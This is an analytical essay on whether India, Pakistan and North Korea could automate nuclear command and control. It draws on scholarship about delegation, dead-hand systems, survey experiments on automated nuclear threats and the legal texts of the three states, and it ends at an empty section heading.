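# Can India, Pakistan and North Korea Automate Nuclear Command?

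## Nuclear command, automation and the three states

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to decide on, order and prevent the use of its nuclear weapons. It includes the radar that detects a missile, the officers who judge whether the signal is real, the leader who chooses a response and the crew that fires. Automation, meaning the use of machines for tasks that people used to do, has been part of this chain for decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea have reason to extend it because an enemy might destroy many of their weapons in a first strike or leave their leaders only minutes to act. To do so, a state needs sensors, computers, data, tests and people who understand the equipment, and it is far from clear that all three have them.

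Governments hide most of the evidence that would settle whether these states can automate nuclear command. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2019) writes that outsiders know little about regional powers' systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Analysts usually infer how these systems work from a state's wider nuclear strategy, and Narang calls himself the worst offender. States have good reason to keep the systems secret, because an adversary who had mapped one might disable a whole arsenal without destroying a warhead. Published laws, government boasts and analysts' inferences are all evidence, but they deserve different weight.

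### The always/never problem

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to fire whenever the rightful leader orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Either goal would be easy to meet alone, but measures that serve one tend to undermine the other. Keeping warheads disassembled in a vault and the codes in the capital guards against a rogue officer, but it could also prevent a loyal crew from launching if the order arrives ten minutes before an attack lands. Giving crews armed missiles and telling them to fire if they lose contact with the capital would make retaliation more certain, but it would also raise the risk of a launch the leader never ordered.

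Positive control makes nuclear weapons usable on order, through measures such as alert crews, protected headquarters and several separate radio links. Negative control prevents their use without an order. The best-known device for negative control is the permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that needs a code and allows only a few tries. Narang points out that even this lock only delays a determined thief or mutineer. Simpler methods include requiring two people to act together and storing warheads away from missiles.

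Assertive and delegative command differ in what happens when a missile unit loses contact with the capital. Under assertive command, the centre holds the authority to use nuclear weapons, so a unit that receives no order does not fire. The force fails safe, but it also cannot retaliate if no order gets through. Under delegative command, the centre has passed authority down and the unit may fire without hearing from the capital, which Narang calls failing deadly. Delegation is formal under predelegation, in which leaders authorise officers in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a further order. States that plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate often lean towards assertive command, while those that rely on nuclear weapons to stop an invading army have more reason to delegate. Few states rely wholly on one system, and a state may move from one towards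 the other as a crisis deepens.

Narang also separates the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. A law can reserve the decision to one man while the brigadier who holds the missile has everything he needs to fire it. Published laws and constitutions deal with authority, but they contain almost nothing about the locks, codes and radios, which are the part of the system where automation would be added.

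### Five tasks for a machine

"Automating nuclear command" can mean handing a machine any of five tasks. In rising order of consequence they are:

1. Detecting an attack. Software reads signals from radars, satellites or seismic stations and raises an alarm when they match a missile launch or a nuclear explosion. People decide whether to believe it.
2. Advising leaders. The machine sorts incoming reports, estimates where the missiles will land and ranks possible replies. The leader still chooses, though from a menu that the machine drew up.
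3. Carrying orders. After the leader has decided, an automated network encrypts the order, finds a working route and repeats the message until the crews have it. A fault here could lose a real order or deliver a false one.
4. Transferring launch authority under set conditions. Suppose that sensors register nuclear blasts on home soil and the capital has sent no signal for an hour. The machine then unlocks the weapons or passes authority to a group of officers, who can still refuse.
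5. Launching. The machine fires the weapons, and no human act comes between its calculation and the launch.

A dead hand is a system that launches, or passes on the authority to launch, when it detects that an attack has destroyed the leadership. It can belong to the fourth task or the fifth, depending on whether anyone is left who could refuse to launch. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the usual example.

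The further along the list a machine works, the fewer people remain who might catch its mistake. Automating the early tasks is also risky because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A leader with five minutes and one screen is likely to do this. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that users of an opaque early-warning system could surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. Errors in the first task are especially dangerous under a policy of launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. Even if a human gives the order under such a policy, the sensor reports are the only evidence for it.

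Much of the disagreement about automation arises because people don't say which task they mean. Those who call the idea unthinkable are probably picturing a machine that launches weapons, while those who call it old news are thinking of detection and communications, so both could be right. Horowitz and colleagues note that many countries already automate parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. They also expect that good automation in these areas could make accidents rarer and give leaders more time.

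Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command systems. They report a working assumption that it mainly helps with predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and has no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. This assumption is about nuclear-armed states in general, not a finding about India, Pakistan or North Korea.

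### Rules and learned behaviour

A machine can do any of the five tasks in two ways. One is a rule-based system, which is software that follows if-then rules written by people. An early-warning rule might sound the alarm if one radar tracks an object moving above a certain speed towards the capital and another radar confirms the track within thirty seconds. An engineer can read the rule, question it and work out beforehand how the system will respond to a given set of signals. Airline autopilots and the automatic controls in nuclear power stations work this way, and Horowitz and colleagues report that nuclear forces have used such systems for decades.

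Machine learning is software whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written out as rules. A developer might label thousands of satellite photographs "missile launcher" or "lorry" and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can then sort unlabelled photographs, but an inspector can learn little from its numbers about why it mistook a particular lorry for a launcher.

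Rule-based systems and machine learning also fail differently. Rule-based systems tend to be brittle, meaning that they work in expected conditions but fail in ones their designers did not foresee. The alarm rule above would miss a real attack if an enemy had destroyed one of the two radars, because it does not cover a missing radar. Machine learning can also be brittle when conditions no longer resemble the training data, and it has weaknesses that an enemy can deliberately exploit. Horowitz and colleagues describe doctored inputs that cause a neural network (the kind of program behind most recent progress) to give a wrong answer with high confidence. They also describe data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples so that the program learns the wrong patterns. They judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.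 The field has had seven years to change since then, so that judgment needs newer evidence before anyone relies on it. But a state can automate a good deal without machine learning. 1970s electronics would be enough for crude automation with simple rules, few sensors and little testing.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Writers on the subject call these three the newer nuclear states because they tested after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea joined it and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. The label is slightly odd for India, which first tested more than fifty years ago, but it fits the three states' command systems better than their weapons. When Pakistan fought India at Kargil in 1999, a year after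 its first tests, it had no dedicated nuclear command system, according to Narang. He also reports rumours that North Korea at one point relied on its mobile phone network to control its weapons.

All the warhead numbers are estimates. Kristensen and Korda base them on the forces they can observe and on the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that each state has probably made. Kristensen also runs the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists, another common source of such figures. Agreement between SIPRI and the Federation, as on India, therefore should not count as independent confirmation.

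India first exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and tested again in May 1998. SIPRI estimates that it had about 190 warheads in January 2026. The Federation gives the same total and counts more than 160 of them as intended for launchers already in operation, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026). Pakistan is India's long-standing adversary, but India now puts more of its effort into longer-range missiles that could reach China. The Nuclear Command Authority, whose Political Council the prime minister chairs, can approve nuclear use, and the military's Strategic Forces Command carries out the decision, according to IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*. India also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and its representative repeated that pledge at the United Nations in October 2025, RNA Media reported. Analysts have long assumed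 that India stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda now think it may have begun to put a few on a single submarine for occasional patrols, though the government has not acknowledged this. If they are right, India has given up this separation, one of the simplest negative controls, for a small part of its force.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's second round of tests, and has around 170 warheads. Its main adversary, India, has stronger conventional forces, so Pakistan designed its arsenal to deter an invasion as well as a nuclear strike. During the four-day conflict of May 2025, India reportedly hit air and missile bases with suspected nuclear roles, and Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif then called a meeting of the National Command Authority (South Asian Voices, 2026). The prime minister chairs the Authority,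 which oversees the arsenal and, on paper, decides on its use.

The 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution and its accompanying laws, all passed in November 2025, have made the army's share of this power larger and harder to measure. They abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had overseen nuclear policy, and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces. They also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, which is included in the Army Act amendments (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025). The prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation, The Express Tribune reported. The commander oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army, according to *Pakistan Army*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

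*How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Indian outlet The Wire, concluded that total authority over the weapons now lies with Munir. A commentary in Asia Times responded to such readings by arguing that the prime minister still chairs the Authority and that control will stay centralised once the government has updated the Authority's founding act. Asia Times has the better case on formal authority, since none of the reported changes removes the prime minister as chair. The Wire's claim is more plausible as a guess about whose view would prevail in an emergency.

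North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, the first in 2006 and the most recent in September 2017. Its main adversaries are the United States and South Korea, and its missiles can also reach Japan. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has assembled around 60 warheads and has the material for at least 90. This is the most uncertain of the three states' warhead counts. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) still gives about 50, while Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reported a think tank's estimate two and a half times SIPRI's.

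Kim Jong Un holds the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. A 2013 law required his "final order", and the revised constitution that South Korea released in May 2026 explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission. The new Article 89 adds that he "may also delegate" authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The Institute regards this as North Korea's first mention of delegation. *Quick Take* (2026), from the North Korea specialist site 38 North, argues instead that Article 89 most likely publicises plans that had existed for years and were already in a September 2022 law.

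The 2022 law does provide for the loss of Kim's control. If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan fixed in advance, according to the text quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The quoted clause doesn't say who would take over, so the constitution does seem to add a recipient for the authority. The clause doesn't mention a machine either. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested in 2022 that it may mean a senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim were dead, in comments carried in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. On his reading the law describes predelegation, whereas it would describe a dead hand if a machine took the official's place. The word "automatically" could apply to either, so it doesn't by itself show that North Korea has automated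 anything.

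## The case that insecure arsenals push states to automate

A government can keep slow, careful people at every step between alarm and launch if it trusts its nuclear weapons to survive a first strike. If it doesn't, it may come to see those people as too slow or too easy to kill. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, the more risk it will accept from automation. They didn't apply the claim to India, Pakistan or North Korea, but it seems to fit all three.

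### From fear to automation

Automation makes a nuclear response faster and steadier but also more brittle. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of missing an attack. If a state with secure submarines fails to notice incoming missiles, it can still retaliate from the submarines, so its leaders can treat an alarm with suspicion and wait. A state with a few exposed bases may have nothing left to retaliate with, so its leaders have a reason to set the sensors to react to weaker signals and to cut out steps before launch, even though this means more false alarms.

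Horowitz and colleagues describe four changes that a state with an insecure arsenal might make. It might automate early warning to gain time, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vessels that can patrol longer than crewed ones, let software choose more of the targets, or adopt more automated launch procedures. They don't expect a state to make all four changes at once. Most of these changes fall short of a dead hand, and a state could make some of them without taking the launch decision away from its leader.

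The argument is strongest where automation looks like the cautious choice. A leader who could lose the arsenal within minutes is under pressure to launch on warning, before he knows whether the alarm is real. If a machine guarantees retaliation after his death, he can wait for the first explosion. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said this was Perimeter's purpose. Its builders wanted to calm their own leaders, so the system could work even if Washington didn't know about it.

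Horowitz and colleagues use "automation" mostly to mean rule-based systems. In 2019 they thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on advanced AI, and a state with a modest electronics industry could act on it, though the system it built might be modest too.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restates the claim with a focus on machine learning. He writes that highly vulnerable nuclear powers, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might be more tempted by automation than others. He does not name India there. Machine learning makes the idea harder to carry out, because a program that learns to recognise a nuclear attack needs examples, and no large set of real attacks exists. Developers would have to train it on simulations.

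Horowitz also argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. He considers the early, overconfident stage the most dangerous. His 2024 study with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it. If that also holds for governments, a state that is new to AI and afraid for its arsenal would have a strong motive to automate and poor judgement about how far to go.

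The same article contains much of the case against. Horowitz points out that militaries want systems that work and like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. He concludes that even militaries afraid of decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order nuclear use, are less likely to fully automate early warning in practice than in theory. On the wider question of how AI affects stability between nuclear powers, he writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment". The insecurity argument is deduced from what governments should want, and very few cases support it.

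### Machines instead of officers

A regime that fears its own army has a separate motive to automate, even if its arsenal is safe from foreign attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a small number of trusted people could control them. Horowitz expanded on this in 2026, arguing that autocrats often promote officers for loyalty over skill, and that many split their armed forces into rival bodies so that none can seize power. Nuclear weapons make the problem of loyalty worse because the ruler needs to be certain that crews will fire when ordered. Replacing officers with software leaves fewer people who might secretly oppose the regime and need watching. Horowitz concedes that autocrats may at first dislike handing any power to a machine, but he thinks distrust of their own people could overcome this.

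The argument fits North Korea well, because one man claims final authority there and has good reason to worry about the loyalty of those who would carry out his launch orders. It fits Pakistan poorly, because the army has seized power several times and already manages the weapons. A prime minister who feared the generals could hardly order them to build a system that bypassed them. An army chief might fear a rogue unit, but vetting and locks are a cheaper way to guard against that. India's military has never taken power, so its civilian leaders have little reason to automate out of fear of a coup.

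Even for North Korea, the idea has two practical flaws. The regime would now have to fear the engineers who write and maintain the software, since they could hide a fault where no guard would find it. A coup can also look like decapitation. If plotters cut the leader's communications, a badly designed dead hand might treat the silence as a sign of his death and launch at a foreign enemy. Requiring proof of a nuclear explosion as well would reduce this danger, but the state would then need sensors it could trust.

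### Pakistan, North Korea and India

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz list three situations that could make automated launch attractive: fear of decapitation, fear of a conventional defeat too fast to respond to, and a losing position on the battlefield. They think most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step.

Pakistan may have reason to fear for its arsenal. India has larger conventional forces, and its missiles could arrive within minutes. India's reported strikes in May 2025 on bases with suspected nuclear roles gave Pakistani planners reason to worry that a conventional war could wear down the arsenal before anyone used a nuclear weapon. But Pakistan designed its arsenal partly to stop an invasion, and it might use nuclear weapons first. When to do so would depend on whether an Indian advance had become unstoppable, and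 that judgement, made in a confused battle, is very hard to write as a rule. Insecurity therefore gives Pakistan a better reason to automate warning, or the delivery of orders to scattered launchers, than to automate launch. This is an inference from its strategy, and no public evidence shows that it has built such systems.

North Korea is the clearest case. The United States and South Korea have far stronger conventional forces, and Kim Jong Un's control of launch authority makes him an obvious target. If killing him could prevent retaliation, a system that retaliates without him would remove much of the reason to kill him. Kim's fear of decapitation and his possible distrust of officers both give him reason to automate.

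North Korea's 2022 nuclear law also contains language that sounds like automation. It orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, but it describes no mechanism for this. It doesn't specify which sensor, computer or officer would establish that the system was in danger, or how much evidence would be enough. The condition is wider than the usual one for a dead hand, which is that the leadership seems to be gone, because a command system can be in danger while Kim is alive and able to give orders.

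The delegation clause in the 2026 constitution makes it easier to imagine people carrying out such a strike. Both clauses are documented as legal texts. North Korea claims that retaliation would be certain, but analysts can only infer whether officers or machines would carry it out, or whether neither would.

India's insecurity comes mostly from China, which has more warheads and stronger conventional forces, while Pakistan adds a second front. Because India promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its strategy depends on some of its arsenal surviving an attack. The promise also removes much of the need for speed, since a government that plans to absorb a first strike can take hours to reply, as long as some leaders survive and can still reach the missile crews. India's insecurity therefore gives it much more reason to automate communications than to automate launch.

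An automated launch system would pose an extra danger for India because it could misjudge which of two enemies had attacked and retaliate against the wrong country. If India has begun to arm a submarine for patrols, as SIPRI's analysts suspect, its leaders should become more confident that they could retaliate. By Horowitz's reasoning, they should then be less interested in risky automation.

### Automation as a threat

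A state might also automate to frighten an opponent. Threatening a nuclear-armed country is difficult because the opponent knows that carrying out the threat would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can win if the other driver sees that he can no longer swerve. An automated launch system could work the same way, because a computer would not factor in the consequences of retaliation unless someone had programmed it to.

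Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain, all describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. They then read an open threat from him to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version, Putin had ordered his military to launch in that case. In the automated version, AI would launch as soon as Russian early-warning systems detected such an attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

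In the first experiment, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told 800 members of the public whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the second experiment, in February 2024, to make the test harder. In the third, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read both versions of the nuclear threat in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

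| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% for the human-controlled threat |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of parliament | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |

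The legislators' answers matter most because legislators are closest to the people who would make the decision. Oddly, automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the system's novelty may have left the legislators less sure of their estimates, and that backing down before a machine might be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses, and 117 people is a small sample. In their later commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effects at 9 to 13 points and call them "meaningful but modest". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is the final version of the study.

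Making an open nuclear threat also worked against Russia in some ways. In the first experiment, it made participants see Russia as more dangerous than the vague warning did, increased their support for military spending and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat didn't significantly add to any of these reactions. It raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points, but legislators' estimates didn't change significantly. Fear of an accident might help the state making the threat, since the threat is meant to frighten the opponent, but it is not a good reason to own the system.

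The experiments tested how British people react to a Russian threat. Russia has a huge arsenal and inherited a semi-automated launch system from the Soviet Union, so participants had some grounds for believing the story. Indian leaders might react differently to Pakistan, as might American or South Korean leaders to North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario with the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and sceptics of nuclear coercion treat Kargil as a failure. We don't know whether an automated threat would have changed India's mind.

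A real government would also struggle to prove that its threat was automated. In the experiments, intelligence agencies established whether it was. In practice, an opponent can't see what a piece of software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so he can no longer swerve but hasn't convinced the other driver of that. Showing the code to an opponent might convince them, but it could also reveal how to defeat the system.

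If belief in an automated system is enough to bring an advantage, a state can bluff by claiming to have one and avoid the risk of running it. Schwartz and Horowitz think that such claims may be more believable from autocracies known to distrust their armies, and that even partial belief could make an opponent hesitate. North Korea's law could therefore be useful to Kim whether or not an automated system exists, which makes the law weak evidence of automation.

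### Motive and practice

Insecurity gives a state a reason to automate, but not the radars, engineers or tests it needs to do so. The two states with the most documented automation, the United States and the Soviet Union, had the largest and best-protected arsenals. In 1968 the United States introduced a network that, once a person had activated it, could pass on launch orders even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Horowitz and colleagues also cite reports that both countries could retarget their missiles in about ten seconds. The Soviet Union feared decapitation when it developed Perimeter, which fits the insecurity argument, but it also had thousands of warheads and a large defence industry. In these cases, money and engineering look at least as important as fear.

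As far as is publicly known, China and Britain have protected their small arsenals without building a machine to launch them. China hid its missiles and later put many of them on mobile launchers. Britain keeps a submarine at sea, and its commander carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. New tunnels and launchers make an arsenal safer from attack without adding a way for it to fire by mistake.

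Weakness can also make a state more careful. A mistaken launch by North Korea at the United States, or by Pakistan at India, would invite retaliation from a stronger enemy and might end the regime that the weapons exist to protect. The insecurity argument rests on the danger of missing a real attack, but for a weak state, responding to a false alarm is just as frightening. Which danger leaders fear more probably depends on how likely they think an attack is, so they might want automation much more during a crisis, which would be a bad time to install a new launch system.

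Defenders of the argument have good replies to some of these objections. They claim only that insecure states should accept more risk than secure ones, other things being equal, and a poor state that automates very little may be taking more risk than a rich one that automates a lot. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because states have reason to keep such systems secret. Moscow didn't tell Washington about Perimeter, and a small state with a simpler system would have even more to lose by revealing its weak points.

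China also offers some support for this argument. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a surprise attack than about false alarms, and that China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner. Insecurity seems to have encouraged China to develop automation that advises people. The argument covers this kind of automation, although it is far from automated launch.

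Hiding mobile launchers may also become less effective if drones, satellites and software get better at finding them. States that rely on hiding could then lose confidence and look for other protection. Horowitz doubts that hiding will become less effective soon, because an attacker would have to find every launcher and hit it before it moved, but leaders might still act on the fear that it will.

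These replies make the argument hard to disprove. If secrecy explains every missing system and any warning software counts as automation, almost nothing could count against it. One modest test is whether insecure states promise to keep people in charge. Horowitz expects them to be less willing to make that promise, and notes that Britain, China, France and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. India, Pakistan and North Korea are not on his list, but neither is Russia, whose absence can't be explained by a small arsenal.

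The other substitute for a machine is predelegation. It needs no new sensors or software, but it needs officers the leader trusts. Kim may have fewer such officers than the leaders of India or Pakistan, and he has the strongest motive to automate. Yet the North Korean constitution released in 2026 lets him delegate to an organisation staffed by people.

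## The case that these states will rely on people

A leader who fears losing contact with his missile crews has options that don't require a computer. He can keep the decision to himself and accept that retaliation may fail, name a successor to give the order if he dies, or let officers fire without orders. India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to use some mix of these. A second view of the three states is therefore that a country short of technology has little need to automate, because people can do the job.

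This case is mostly right about how these states run their arsenals today, but it is less secure as a prediction. Leaders in all three have relied on people mainly because of invasion threats and distrust at home, which better or worse computers would not change.

### When leaders remove the locks

Someone has to fire the missile, so Narang argues that every nuclear-armed state eventually gives a crew the physical ability to use its weapon, whoever holds the legal authority. States differ in when they remove the negative controls, such as codes and separate storage, that stop the crew from firing. He ties the timing to each state's strategy and distinguishes four moments:

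- In peacetime. British submarine crews carry everything they need to launch. A government might allow this because it trusts its crews, or because it fears that its command system would fail at the first shot. Narang thinks that probably no state delegates out of such fear today, though Pakistan may have done so briefly between its 1998 tests and the Kargil war.
- Early in a crisis. The state keeps tight control in peacetime, but it expects an enemy to attack its communications and won't risk waiting.
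- In the middle of a war. Israel in 1973 and South Africa in the 1980s saw their weapons partly as a way to alarm the United States into helping them. Such a state might reveal or test a weapon without ever giving one to its armed forces.
- Late in a war, perhaps after a nuclear attack. China has planned to release weapons to its missile units only with the order to launch.

Waiting until late in a war to give crews the ability to fire takes a lot of technology. The leader's order has to reach them after nuclear explosions have damaged the network, and no government can fully test that beforehand. Storing warheads away from missiles is cheaper, but it keeps the weapons under control only until the state assembles them. A poor state may then have to give crews everything they need to fire, because it can't rely on reaching them later. So poor states tend to control their weapons tightly in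 peacetime and loosen that control suddenly when a crisis begins.

Narang places Pakistan and North Korea among the states that would delegate launch authority early. Pakistan wants to be able to stop an Indian invasion with short-range Nasr missiles, which would have to be near the front and ready to fire before Indian forces overran them or cut their radio links. He expects Pakistan to start assembling them when it sees the Indian army mobilise. An American attack on North Korea could sever Kim Jong Un's communications within hours, so Kim would have to assume he couldn't give a firing order later.

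India is harder to place. It built its force to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which suits late delegation. But by 2019 Narang saw signs that it might release weapons sooner, to hit Pakistan's long-range missiles first. He also thinks India could keep a tight hold on its land-based missiles while giving submarine crews the ability to fire from the time they leave port. He presents all these placements as hypotheses, derived largely from strategy.

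### Neighbours, rivals and generals

Giles David Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, also classifies states by when they delegate, and tries to explain why they differ. Under delegative control, crews already have the ability to fire in peacetime. Under conditional control they receive it early in a crisis, and under assertive control only late in one. He predicts which type a state will adopt from three variables, considered in a fixed order.

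He first asks whether the state has a neighbour that could defeat it quickly with conventional forces. The neighbour must be decisively stronger, and the ground between them must be passable. A state in this position wants an invader to believe that even a limited attack could bring a nuclear reply, so it can't hold its weapons back until late in a war. Cold War France, facing the Soviet army, gave one of its armies the ability to use battlefield nuclear weapons.

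The next variable is whether coups, rebellion or mass protest threaten the regime. Rulers under such threats want to keep nuclear weapons away from rivals, protect them from theft and use them as a symbol of their right to govern. A state with a stronger neighbour can be expected to delegate control in peacetime if its regime is secure, and to compromise on conditional control if it is not. A state with only domestic enemies can be expected to choose assertive control.

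If neither threat exists, the outcome depends on how much autonomy the armed forces have. Officers generally want custody of the weapons and freedom to plan their use. Arceneaux thinks they get both where they have a lot of autonomy, as in Britain, and neither where civilians keep them out of such decisions.

| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger neighbour within easy reach | No | Yes, India | Yes, American and South Korean forces |
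| Domestic threat to the regime | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military autonomy | Low | Doesn't affect the result | Doesn't affect the result |
| Predicted control | Assertive | Conditional | Conditional |

Arceneaux reports that his theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine if he leaves out North Korea for lack of data. That is a good record, but with so few cases, one judgement about one country can matter a lot. India's result depends on whether China counts as a threat of the relevant kind. China has stronger forces, but Arceneaux doesn't count it because the Himalayan border favours the defender and the Indian officials he interviewed thought a wider war unlikely. If he had counted it, his theory would predict that India delegates in peacetime, which is close to the opposite of what it does. He held those interviews before Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly clash in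 the Galwan Valley in June 2020.

Arceneaux's results also bear on the argument that insecurity leads to automation. He tests whether states delegate because their arsenals are vulnerable, and finds little support for the idea. India borders two nuclear-armed states and still keeps tight control of its weapons. Pakistan plans to delegate early, but in his account it does so to stop the Indian army, not to save its arsenal from a nuclear strike. Britain delegated before it worried about losing its bombers to a Soviet first strike, and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. If fear for the arsenal hasn't been a strong reason to delegate, which takes few resources, it may not be a strong reason to automate either.

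The two fears have become harder to separate for Pakistan since India's strikes in May 2025, and a Pakistani planner might now want early delegation because of both.

Narang and Arceneaux agree about Pakistan and North Korea, but their views aren't independent, because Narang sat on Arceneaux's dissertation committee and Arceneaux takes many of his facts about India and Pakistan from Narang's 2014 book. They differ on India, where Arceneaux expects tight control to last.

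### What officials have described

India has the best-documented system of the three. In Arceneaux's account, only the prime minister can order nuclear use, and a designated successor takes over if he dies. The prime minister's office must separately approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. At least two people must take part in each step. Until at least the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation held the triggers, and the armed forces held only the missiles and aircraft. A crew also seems to need a centrally held code for the last stage of arming a weapon.

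Indian politicians built this system largely because they distrusted soldiers. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared nuclear weapons would give the military a way to challenge them. To guard against a coup, India divided the parts of the bomb among different organisations rather than replacing officers with a machine.

That division is getting harder to maintain. India increasingly seals missiles in canisters with the warhead already attached, and a submarine has to carry its warheads on board. Former officials told Arceneaux that codes and procedures would preserve civilian control. One had commanded India's nuclear forces and another had been deputy national security adviser, so they were well placed to know, but they were also defending a system they had helped to run. On any submarine that India has armed for patrol, civilian control would now depend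 on those codes instead of on keeping warheads apart from missiles, and no public evidence shows how well the codes work.

Pakistan also keeps its weapons in parts during peacetime. Analysts believe that it stores nuclear cores apart from detonators and warheads apart from missiles, though the parts may be less than ten kilometres from each other and some may share a site. Khalid Kidwai, who from 2000 to 2013 ran the military body that manages the arsenal, has said that the weapons have locks with twelve-character codes.

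Officers could probably bypass those locks in a war. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the same body, wrote in 2003 that the units holding the weapons had to be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch if no order arrived. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general who later became national security adviser, suggested in 2004 that bases held the codes and that junior officers could put them together on their commanders' orders. Arceneaux concludes that a field commander who lost contact with his superiors could probably authorise nuclear use himself.

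This is good evidence that Pakistan has planned for units to be able to fire on their own. It doesn't prove predelegation, because it doesn't establish that any officer has standing permission to fire. The two statements about launch procedures are also more than twenty years old, and predate the Nasr missile and the 2025 changes to the high command. Pakistani officials also have reason to tell India that cut-off units would fire, to deter it, and to reassure Washington that they couldn't.

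Much less is known about North Korea. Kim has publicised a picture of a red button on his desk, which Narang interprets as a claim that Kim alone controls the weapons. State media reported in 2016 that the weapons had to be ready to fire at any moment. Arceneaux thinks a party military committee probably keeps the warheads until Kim releases them, and he found no evidence of technical locks. If there are none, the crews could fire as soon as they received the warheads.

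Narang and Ankit Panda (War on the Rocks, 2017) compared North Korea's position to Pakistan's during the Kargil war and the 2001–02 standoff with India. In both cases, a new nuclear state was preparing for a crisis with a stronger enemy, and it was unclear who would decide to assemble, move and fire its weapons.

North Korea has since built forces that make the problem worse. In February 2026 it presented 50 new launchers for 600-millimetre nuclear-capable rockets. The political scientist Robert Kelly (2026) argues that a war could isolate Pyongyang and leave such weapons unusable unless frontline commanders could fire them without its orders. He infers this from the weapons and doesn't report any order to delegate.

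Kim could also plan for his death without giving the decision to frontline officers. The National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes delegation to the military from devolution, in which authority over the weapons passes down a fixed line of political successors. The 2026 constitution lets Kim delegate to the state's nuclear command organisation. This could allow either arrangement, because the clause doesn't settle whether that body would act as a political successor or as a military headquarters.

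### Small arsenals and simple procedures

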